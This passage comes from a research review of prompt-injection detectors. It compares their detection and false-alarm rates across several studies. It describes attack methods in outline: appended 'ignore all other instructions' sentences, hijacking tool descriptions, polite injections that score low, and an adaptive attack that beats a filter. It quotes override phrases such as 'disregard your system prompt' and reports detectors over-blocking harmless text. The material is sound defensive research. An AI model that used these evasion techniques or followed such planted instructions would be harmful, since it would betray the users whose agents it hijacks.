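To measure false alarms, the researchers took 1,000 spam emails without injections and combined each with 10 different prompts, producing 10,000 summaries. They ran the same test on another method, self-reflection, in which Gemini itself receives a description of prompt injection and answers whether one is present. The two methods flagged the following shares:

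| Input | Classifier, Flash | Classifier, Pro | Self-reflection, Flash | Self-reflection, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic injections | 63.6% | 97.6% | 65.1% | 100% |
| Beam Search injections | 71.1% | 95.7% | 68.6% | 100% |
| TAP injections | 89% | 96.4% | 88.4% | 98.7% |
| Harmless spam emails | 82.1% | 31.1% | 0% | 2% |

The classifier caught most of the fluent injections that the perplexity filter missed, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable in this form. In the Flash experiment, it flagged harmless spam more often than it flagged two of the three kinds of injection. If 1% of emails contained a Beam Search injection, only 0.87% of the emails it flagged would contain one, a lower share than among all emails. In the Pro experiment, the share of flagged emails containing an injection would be about 3% at the same base rate.

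Shi and colleagues attribute the false alarms to ShieldGemma's training. It learned to detect harmful content, and spam probably resembles some of that content. The self-reflection results support this explanation. Gemini rarely mistook the same spam for an injection, and its detection rates were similar to the classifier's or higher, so spam is not inherently hard to tell apart from these injections. However, self-reflection depended heavily on its wording, with detection rates ranging from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection.

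An earlier experiment suggests that the problem also affects models that weren't built for moderation. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, by asking it whether to let a text through to another language model. GPT-4 stopped every injection, but it also stopped 83% of clean texts from a spam-detection task and 93% from a hate-speech task, compared with 15% to 38% for the other five tasks. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's training had made it too cautious. Asking a model whether to let a text through can also lead it to object to offensive content, whether or not the text contains instructions.

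Because the test used spam, the 82.1% and 31.1% figures are hard to apply to a normal inbox. Invoices and messages from colleagues look less like harmful content than spam does, so the classifier might flag fewer of them. But an agent that reads someone's email will also encounter spam, and a detector that flags it would stop many harmless tasks.

The decision rule may also have contributed. The classifier flags a text whenever "yes" is more likely than "no", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In the example above, "yes" has 53% of the combined probability, so a threshold of 0.9 would let the text pass. Shi and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold on harmless data, as they did for perplexity. Until someone does, the classifier's detection rates cannot be compared directly with the perplexity filter's, because those were measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

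They also suggest training the classifier specifically on injections and giving it only the retrieved email, because the rest of the prompt has little to do with whether the email contains an injection. Neither change would stop an injection from targeting the classifier as well as the agent, a weakness they also mention, since the classifier is itself a language model that processes the attacker's text.

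These results are from 2025, and Google has since replaced the models tested. Shi and colleagues also found that a defense's performance on Gemini 1.5 often did not carry over to Gemini 2.0. Later prompted judges raise far fewer false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged between 3.77% and 4.84% of harmless web pages, the lowest rate among the leading models tested.

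## Scorers that learn only from normal data

A perplexity filter compares a text with language in general, while a strict anomaly detector can compare it with what a particular application normally receives. Unlike a classifier, the detector needs no examples of attacks, so its operator does not have to guess what the next attack will look like. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that labeled attacks rarely cover everything a deployed system will face.

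In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize unsafe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure that its training data left out. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier caught 46% of the jailbreaks. Adding two anomaly scores, both fitted only to safe conversations, raised this to 70%. The average detection rate over all seven kinds rose less, from 39% to 46%.

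### From text to a distance

An anomaly scorer first converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers. It can use an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, or take the hidden states of the agent's own language model. The scorer then summarizes the vectors of many normal texts, in the simplest case by their average and how they vary. It measures how far a new text's vector is from this summary and flags the text if the distance exceeds a threshold. The same steps work for records of an agent's tool calls.

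A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If the normal vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new vector *x* is

*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. For a vector with a single number, the formula gives that number's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the normal vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a large distance corresponds exactly to a low probability, as *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains.

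As an invented two-dimensional example, take a banking tool that returns account statements, and describe each statement by its length and its number of digits. Past statements average 1,000 characters with a standard deviation of 200, and 300 digits with a standard deviation of 60. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, because longer statements list more transactions. If *u* and *v* are a new statement's deviations from the two averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation, the formula becomes

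*d*² = (*u*² − 2*ruv* + *v*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose two new statements each have 1,400 characters, but one has 420 digits and the other has 180. Both are two standard deviations from the average in length and in digit count. The first fits the usual pattern, in which longer statements have more digits, and its distance is 2.1. The second is long but has few digits, as a statement containing a paragraph of planted instructions might, and its distance is 8.9. A threshold of 3.0 therefore flags only the second. If past statements follow a Gaussian distribution, that threshold also flags about 1% of normal statements.

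Accounting for these correlations can make a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the average safe text gave an AUROC of 0.73, and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.94.

Vectors used in practice have thousands of numbers, so even normal texts lie far from the average. With 1,024 numbers, a typical Gaussian point has a Mahalanobis distance of about √1,024 = 32, so operators set the threshold from the scores of normal texts. The covariance matrix also has too many entries to estimate from a few hundred texts. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so many scorers ignore most of the correlations or shrink them toward zero.

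A single average also describes normal data badly if the data falls into separate groups, such as invoices and newsletters. A one-class boundary handles this better. The standard method, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around the regions where normal examples lie, leaving out a small share of them chosen in advance, such as 5%. The boundary can bend or enclose several regions, and the scorer flags whatever falls outside it.

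### An early test on quiz prompts

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, ran an early test of this approach on injected instructions. A language model processes text in layers, and their "tuned lens" translates the hidden state after each layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks. For the attack, they appended a sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

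For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every possible answer at every layer and joined these numbers into one vector. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the vectors of normal prompts only. One of them, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point's surroundings are emptier than those of its neighbors. For comparison, they also computed a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states of the middle layer. The AUROCs were:

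| Task | Kind of question | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis variant | Accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% → 0% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 61% → 7% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% → 49% |
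| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.81 | 0.57 | 44% → 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.73 | 0.73 | 73% → 32% |
| MC TACO | Common sense about time | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| SciQ | Science exam | 0.64 | 0.75 | 96% → 63% |

The lens-based detector was near-perfect on five tasks and much weaker on the other four. Belrose and colleagues note that it worked best where the injection pushed accuracy well below chance, which suggests that it partly measures how much the injection changed the model's answer. That would be useful, since an injection that the model ignores does little harm. But on ARC-Easy, the AUROC was only 0.73 even though the injection cut accuracy by more than half. The simpler Mahalanobis score did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge.

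Quiz prompts are an easy kind of normal data to learn because all the prompts for one task follow the same template, with worked examples and then a question in a fixed format. The injection was also the same sentence each time, apart from the wrong answer, and always came at the end. Almost any added sentence might have stood out, including a harmless one, but the test had no prompts with harmless additions. An inbox contains receipts, arguments, forwarded jokes and text in several languages, so its normal vectors spread over a much larger region, where an injection's vector could also fall. The AUROCs therefore show that an injection can leave a trace in a model's internals, but they provide little evidence about how often such a detector would flag harmless tool results.

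### Probes trained on harmless agent runs

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, moved closer to real agents by using the AgentDojo benchmark. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, only on runs without attacks. The probe read the hidden state just before the model wrote a tool call and estimated whether the call would be wrong, meaning that it would differ from the benchmark's reference solution.

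The probe is not an anomaly detector in the strict sense, because it learned from both correct and incorrect calls. However, it tests a related hope, that a scorer fitted to harmless runs will still work when someone attacks the agent. Bhandari and Lingthep tested it on tasks it had not trained on, in harmless runs and under three kinds of attack. They compared it with simple measures of the model's uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens as it writes the call. Each cell gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of entropy:

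| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.76 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly changed the probe's performance, but it was mediocre to begin with. Under system override, the probe for the 14B model did worse than guessing, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve comparisons, but only the gap for the 14B model under system override was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

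The probe is meant to flag incorrect calls, whether or not an injection caused them, so none of these numbers is a detection rate for injections. It should flag an agent that ignores an injection but enters the wrong date, and pass one that reads an injection and still makes the correct call. The study also used stored runs, so it does not show whether blocking the flagged calls would have stopped attacks, or how many tasks blocking them would have ruined.

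### False alarms on harmful prompts

Two larger studies from 2026 report false-positive rates for scorers that learn only from safe data. Both cover harmful prompts, such as requests for dangerous information, but not tool results.

*Trust The Typical* learned what is normal from about 40,000 safe prompts written for AI assistants. It converts each prompt into vectors with three embedding models and measures how the prompt sits among its nearest safe neighbors. A one-class SVM or a mixture of several Gaussians then turns these measurements into a score. Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones:

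| Test set | Contents | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.0–2.5% |
| Davidson | Hate speech and offensive tweets | 3.5–3.7% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 16–17% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreaks | 45–54% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 59–68% |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 22–25% |

The false-alarm rates on tweets are probably low partly because the safe texts in those tests were prompts for an assistant, and tweets do not read like prompts. The test did not include harmless tweets, which might also have scored high. On MaliciousInstruct, where the harmful texts are also requests to an assistant, the scorer had to flag more than half of the safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. An operator could not set this threshold without labeled attacks, because it depends on the scores of the harmful prompts.

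*Local Sparsity* uses hidden states instead of embeddings. Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and took the hidden state at the end of the model's response. They converted each state into 16,384 features, only a small fraction of which are active at once, and grouped the safe examples into clusters. In the simpler of their two versions, the score is the distance to the nearest cluster's center, measured only on the features that are most often active. The score depends on a finished response, so it comes too late to screen a tool result.

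On the five larger models, the two versions had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe cases, while a classifier trained on labeled unsafe examples caught at least 90%. This comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on the same categories of harm used in the test, so the gap could be narrower for a new kind of attack.

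Chen and colleagues also tested harmless text from two sources missing from the safe data, a sentence-completion test and a set of ordinary requests for help. With the threshold still set for 5% false alarms on familiar text, the simpler version flagged between 12% and 92% of this unfamiliar text, depending on the model. They reduced the rate to at most 4.1% by adjusting the scores separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples and 1% of the unsafe ones. But 1% of the unsafe examples is roughly 3,000 labeled cases, so the corrected scorer does need attack examples. They advise against using such detectors alone, because an operator tired of false alarms may loosen the threshold and let more unsafe inputs through.

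### Unusual is not malicious

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is, but its operator wants to know whether the input is malicious. These can differ, since an injection can look like normal text and an unusual input can be harmless. Ganguly and colleagues argue that prompt injections are out of distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. If that were true, a good enough model of normal text would catch every injection.

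Harmless text can be very unusual. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe English conversations into Swahili. Their classifier alone flagged none of the translations. When they added a Mahalanobis score, again with a threshold that flagged 1% of safe English conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of the translations, although only the language had changed.

Malicious text can also be quite ordinary. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) studies attackers who write a tool's description so that agents will choose that tool over its competitors. The researchers added seven such descriptions to a collection of 199 harmless ones and seven to a collection of 9,650. Plain and windowed perplexity filters both missed most of the malicious descriptions. Praise for a tool is normal in a tool description, even when the author wrote it to hijack the agent's choice.

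Trained classifiers also miss attacks that look ordinary. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three trained detectors on politely worded instructions hidden in a harmless document, and their scores were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one detector, the harmless document itself lowered the score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. So the fact that anomaly detectors miss such attacks is not in itself a reason to prefer a classifier. The stronger reason is that anomaly detectors raise false alarms on unfamiliar text, as the Swahili test shows.

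### Defining normal for one tool

Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that both examples use too broad a definition of normal. The detector flagged Swahili because its normal data contained none. After Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to that data, the share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, still well above the intended 1%, with no loss in the detection of unsafe conversations.

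A narrow definition of normal could also make polite injections stand out. A request to forward a file is ordinary English, but it would be very odd in the output of a tool that returns only dates and amounts. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* relies on the same mismatch but computes no anomaly score, so its results cannot show how often a scorer built for one tool would raise false alarms.

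*Local Sparsity* provides indirect evidence that one definition of normal fits different kinds of text badly. For one model, Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. The shared threshold, set for 5% false alarms overall, flagged no safe examples in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe examples in each of seven others.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Its scorer measures how much a model's hidden state changes from each layer to the next just before the model starts to respond. It compares these changes with those on clean examples, using a simplified Mahalanobis distance at each layer, and then combines the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance. It decides before the model writes anything, so it can stop a tool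 call.

They tested it on BIPIA, an injection benchmark, with one assistant that answers questions about emails and another that answers questions about code. For each test, they fitted the scorer to 80 clean examples from the same application. It flagged every injection written in plain language, for all four models and both assistants. It also flagged all malicious code planted in emails, where code is out of place. When the malicious code was in material for the coding assistant, the detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%, depending on the model. These results fit both sides of the argument, since a narrow definition of normal helps the scorer detect text that does not belong but helps less when the attack resembles the legitimate content.

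The definition had to be narrow, because a scorer fitted to general instructions did not carry over to emails or code. A small sample may be enough, since 80 examples sufficed here and a busy tool could produce that many in a day. But someone has to check that the examples contain no injections, or the scorer would learn to treat injections as normal.

False alarms remain the main weakness. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10% and got 13% to 19%, which they attribute to the small number of examples. At 13%, a task that needs ten harmless results would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. At the same rate, if 1% of inputs contained injections and the scorer detected them all, only 7% of its alarms would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the reported detection rates would no longer apply.

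Emails and code are also broader categories than the output of one tool. A scorer fitted to a single tool with a fixed format might do much better, but none of these studies built one and measured its false alarms. Min and colleagues also did not establish how well their scorer would work against an attacker who rewrites an injection until its score looks normal.

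## Trigger words and harmless instructions: the NotInject test

Anomaly detectors raise false alarms on text that is unlike their normal data. Classifiers trained on attacks tend to flag harmless text that resembles an attack, which is known as over-defense. In an example from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code, and ProtectAI's detector classifies the question as an injection.

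### How a classifier learns a trigger word

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a typical training set in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* They took about 19,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, and inserted an unrelated instruction at the start, middle or end of 60% of them. They then used the labeled passages to train several small language models, including DeBERTa, which many injection detectors use.

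DeBERTa converts a passage into a vector, and a final layer converts the vector into two numbers, *z*₁ for "injected" and *z*₀ for "clean". The probability of an injection is

*p* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₀))

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. An injected passage with *p* = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with *p* = 0.99 adds only 0.01.

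A detector can reduce its training loss by using any feature that separates injected texts from harmless ones, whether or not that feature has anything to do with hijacking an agent. Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 300 of 1,000 injected training texts and in 3 of 1,000 harmless ones. A rule that flags every text containing the word is right about 300 of the 303 texts it flags, so training will favor it.

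Shire and Kim saw this directly in the simplest detector they trained, which adds up a learned weight for each word or pair of words. The security-related words with the largest weights included "tool" (5.9), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5). The detector gave a probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. DeBERTa has no such list of weights to inspect, so Shire and Kim only hypothesize that it relies on similar shortcuts.

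### Building NotInject

Li and Liu built NotInject to measure this problem. They ranked words by frequency in separate collections of injections and ordinary prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed candidates that had little to do with attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated from 1 to 5 how often each remaining word appears in attacks, and the researchers kept words with an average above 3.

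The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write 339 harmless texts containing these trigger words: 113 with one, 113 with two and 113 with three. They checked every text, first with a language model and then by hand. Most are things a user might type, such as everyday or programming questions and requests for fiction. About a quarter are multilingual.

The table gives the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged. The last column covers attacks from BIPIA, the injection benchmark.

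| Detector | NotInject, all | One trigger word | Three trigger words | Other harmless prompts | BIPIA injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94% | 95% | 94% | 65% | 89% |
| Deepset | 95% | 95% | 96% | 66% | 85% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 97% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 24% | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 10% | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 40% |
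| GPT-4o, prompted | 13% | 4% | 21% | 9% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 13% | 9% | 19% | 14% | 68% |

PIGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. They first called it InjecGuard and renamed it for the published version of the paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), *PIGuard*. The figures here are from the 2024 version, but the two versions report nearly the same improvement in average accuracy over the best earlier open detector, 30.8% and 30.4%.

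ProtectAI v2's results are the clearest evidence that trigger words cause false alarms. It flagged 24% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 54% of those with three, compared with 14% of other harmless prompts. The evidence from Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard is weaker because they also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts.

PromptGuard's result on NotInject may depend more on the kind of text than on its vocabulary. PromptGuard flagged at most 0.2% of clean documents when Chen and colleagues tested it. NotInject consists largely of requests to an assistant, and a detector that looks for instructions inside documents could flag almost any request. A NotInject score is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector will flag tool results.

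The test also doesn't measure missed attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content, flagged only one of the 339 prompts but missed most of the injections.

Trigger words are not the only cause of errors on NotInject. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted a sample of its detector's false alarms on the set by type. Technical instructions accounted for 30%, discussions of security or platforms for 26%, words with several meanings for 20%, and creative or role-play prompts for 16%.

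### PIGuard's training method

Li and Liu first trained a detector in the usual way, on data from 20 public datasets and 435 generated injections in formats that the datasets rarely covered, such as emails, JSON and spreadsheets. They then gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged showed a learned bias.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens. The researchers added these texts to the training data and trained the detector again from scratch. They call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". Its effect on false alarms and detection was:

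| Training data | NotInject flagged | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 injections in rare formats | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 harmless texts, retrained from scratch | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The extra injections improved detection but also increased over-defense by 11 percentage points. The harmless texts more than reversed that increase. Retraining from scratch was essential, because when the researchers instead continued training the existing detector on the new texts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

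Increasing the number of harmless texts from 500 to 2,000 reduced false alarms on NotInject from 25.4% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of injections detected from 80.6% to 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, which slightly favors their method.

NotInject is also an easy test for this method in particular. None of its prompts were in the training data, but the same model wrote both NotInject and the harmless training texts, using the same prompt and including one to three suspicious words in each text. On difficult harmless texts from another benchmark, the method reduced false alarms only from 12.1% to 8.9%. Tool results differ even more from the training texts, and Liu found that PIGuard flags 29.5% of the harmless ones in AgentDojo.

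### PIDS-Bench: harmless prompts from other sources

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim tested whether over-defense also affects prompts that were not generated from a list of trigger words. They took 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security, system prompts or model behavior from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They wrote another 600 to be as difficult as possible, including explanations of attacks, security documentation and role-play. A second annotator labeled a sample of 200 without seeing the first annotator's labels, and they disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

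They also reformatted 333 of the difficult prompts in three ways: as a value in a JSON record, surrounded by other text, and after a prefix resembling a system prompt. The seven detectors comprised three that they trained themselves and four public ones. Their false-positive rates, at a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's own default, were:

| Detector | Public collections | Written for the test | Reformatted |
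|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight model (trained) | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (small version) | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had relatively low false-alarm rates on NotInject partly because they flagged few prompts of any kind. On the ordinary test set, they caught only 37% and 42% of the injections, respectively. The trained DeBERTa model caught about 98% at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, so its false alarms on NotInject don't come from poor performance overall.

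A higher threshold would not reduce false positives much. The DeBERTa model gave 32% of the difficult prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, so few scores fell in between. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept the detector's overall performance high, and the lowest average false-positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6%.

Trigger words explain only part of this. The DeBERTa model flagged 59% of public prompts that contained explicit instruction patterns, such as "act as" followed by a role, and 25% of the others. Formatting also mattered, as the model flagged 72% of the reformatted prompts in JSON and 92% of those with a system-like prefix. These prompts were already difficult, so the 72% does not apply to the ordinary JSON records that many tools return.

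Changes in subject matter also caused errors. The word-weight model flagged 25% of harmless legal texts from European Court of Human Rights cases, but none of the harmless medical texts. DistilBERT flagged 3% of harmless code, but caught only 44% of injections written in the style of code.

Shire and Kim also retrained their detectors with 419 harmless prompts that resemble injections. The DeBERTa model's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, which resembled the new training examples. On the public prompts, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A low rate on a test like NotInject can therefore mean that a detector has learned the style of the test.

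They warn that these rates, all measured on prompts chosen to provoke errors, do not predict how often a deployed detector would raise false alarms. To estimate that, an operator must know how common such prompts are in the application. If 2% of harmless inputs resembled the public prompts and the rest were ordinary, the DeBERTa model would flag about 1.8% of all harmless inputs. At a security company where half of the harmless inputs resembled those prompts, it would flag about 16%. Both estimates assume that inputs resemble the test prompts, which were all single messages in English.

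### Over-defense on unfamiliar documents

Chen and colleagues measured over-defense on documents instead of prompts. They trained detectors on passages from either SQuAD or TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting web pages, and tested each on 900 clean documents from both:

| Model | Trained on | Clean SQuAD flagged | Clean TriviaQA flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | SQuAD | 0% | 12.4% |
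| DeBERTa | TriviaQA | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | SQuAD | 0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | TriviaQA | 18.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | SQuAD | 0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | TriviaQA | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The detectors flagged almost no familiar documents by mistake, but their false-alarm rate reached 27% on unfamiliar ones. The DeBERTa model trained on SQuAD still caught at least 92% of every type of attack on TriviaQA documents, so it would have scored very well on a test containing only attacks, which cannot measure false alarms.

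Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to TriviaQA's web pages being less fluent than SQuAD's prose. Harmless commands in the web pages may also contribute. One of the paper's sample pages, from a hotel, urges the reader to book a room today. The SQuAD detectors were trained on injections that were all instructions and clean passages that were mostly factual prose, so a detector could have learned to flag any command.

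Training on fewer injections generally reduced false alarms, but it reduced detection more. For Qwen2-0.5B, cutting the share of injected documents from 20% to 10% increased false alarms. Using a general-purpose model without special training did not solve the problem either. Llama 3 8B, prompted to look for injections, flagged 2.6% of clean SQuAD documents but 76% of clean TriviaQA documents.

### When the data contains real instructions

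A filter can avoid some of these errors if it also receives the user's request. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to copy a tool result while leaving out any injection. They point to a harmless email in AgentDojo, titled "TODOs for the week", which consists of commands that a filter should preserve.

An early version of their filter did not receive the user's request. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones. The final version receives the request. With this version, GPT-4o completed 79.4% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, compared with 81.4% without a filter. Each of four standard attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

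Suppose a user asks an agent for the ingredients in a cookie recipe. The page lists flour, butter and sugar, then has the heading "Instructions" followed by "Preheat the oven" and "Bake for 12 minutes". A detector that has learned to associate the word "instructions" with attacks may flag the page. If the system drops flagged pages, the agent loses the ingredients the user asked for.

DataFilter's prompt tells it to remove commands and keep only content that supports the user's task. The baking steps are not an injection, but deleting them would follow that rule and do no harm here. If the user had asked how long to bake the cookies, deleting the same steps would remove the answer. A detector that receives only the page must give the page the same score in both cases.

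The recipe is still fairly easy to classify from its words, because the steps are clearly meant for a cook. It is harder when the instruction is something an agent could carry out. Take the sentence "Run install.sh before you continue", where install.sh is a small program, and put it in three places:

| Where the sentence appears | What the user asked for | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
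| A colleague's email | A summary of new email | Report the request without running the program |
| The setup file of the user's own project | To get the project running | Run the program |
| An attacker's post on a help forum | An explanation of an error message | Ignore the sentence |

Only the forum post is an injection, but all three contain the same words. If a detector scored 100 such sentences, including five attacks, it could either flag them all and raise 95 false alarms or pass them all and miss the five attacks. The surrounding text may help, since an email looks different from a forum post, but an attacker can imitate either.

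The same text from the same source can also call for different actions, depending on whether the user authorized the agent to act on instructions from that source, and for what purpose. If the user had told the agent to do whatever the colleague's email asks, the agent should run the program. If the user had asked only what the project does, the agent should read the setup file without following it.

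Knowing the user's request is not always enough to tell whether an instruction is harmful, however. A user may ask an agent to set up a project from a public repository without knowing that an attacker wrote its setup file. The user has authorized the agent to follow the file, but not to run a program that steals passwords. The instruction to run that program could be identical to one in an honest project, so the agent's operator would have to check what the program does.

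An attacker can also write an injection to fit the user's request. Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter against an automated attack that used knowledge of how the defense worked and repeatedly revised its text. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases with DataFilter and 100% without a defense. Some of the successful injections were presented as a necessary step of the user's task.

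## Fifteen detectors on an agent's own tool results

NotInject and PIDS-Bench measure false alarms on prompts that a person might type. A detector inside an agent mostly processes text such as calendar entries, lists of transactions and one-line confirmations. In October 2026, Liu tested detectors on this kind of text to find out whether scores on public benchmarks predict how detectors behave inside an agent.

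Anyone can download the fifteen detectors, though some require accepting a license first. Liu started with the most popular ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added several from 2026 that were built for agents. The oldest dates from 2023, and they range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Liu left out two detectors from the NotInject test, Deepset and Fmops, because in early checks both flagged every harmless excerpt from the introductory files of software projects. Fmops also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

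### Replaying tasks without a model

AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model, in simulated accounts. The tools returned 339 results over 97 tasks. The simulation contained no attacker's text, so nobody had to judge whether the results were harmless.

Liu produced injected results by filling every placeholder in the accounts with one of AgentDojo's attack texts and running the same calls again. Results that differed from their clean versions counted as injected, and the rest as harmless.

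Liu had first tried a simpler method, searching each result for the attack text, but it failed. AgentDojo prints its results in YAML, a format that lists the name and value of each field, and the printed YAML splits long passages across lines. The search therefore missed one of the attack texts every time and labeled those results harmless. A detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

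The main test set combines three attack texts and has 585 harmless and 432 injected results. A second set uses five other attack texts and has 975 harmless and 720 injected results. Both sets work out to 195 harmless and 144 injected results per attack text, which add up to the original 339. So the 585 harmless results are the same 195 counted three times.

For each detector, Liu set a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the harmless results and measured the share of injected results that scored above it. With 195 distinct results, this limit allows only one false alarm, since two would be 1.03%.

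### τ-bench and BIPIA

Liu repeated the procedure on a second agent benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), to see whether the results held elsewhere. *τ-bench* simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes orders or reservations in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome. The benchmark tests whether agents follow company rules reliably, and it contains no attacks.

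Liu replayed the correct calls for 675 of these tasks and obtained 1,533 harmless results in JSON. Liu chose to put the attacks in the product names in the shop's catalog, because an outside seller would supply those names on a marketplace. Adding 62 instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection, to the names of products that the agent looks up gave 584 injected results. Liu used the original τ-bench; Sierra, the company behind it, released successors in June 2025 and March 2026.

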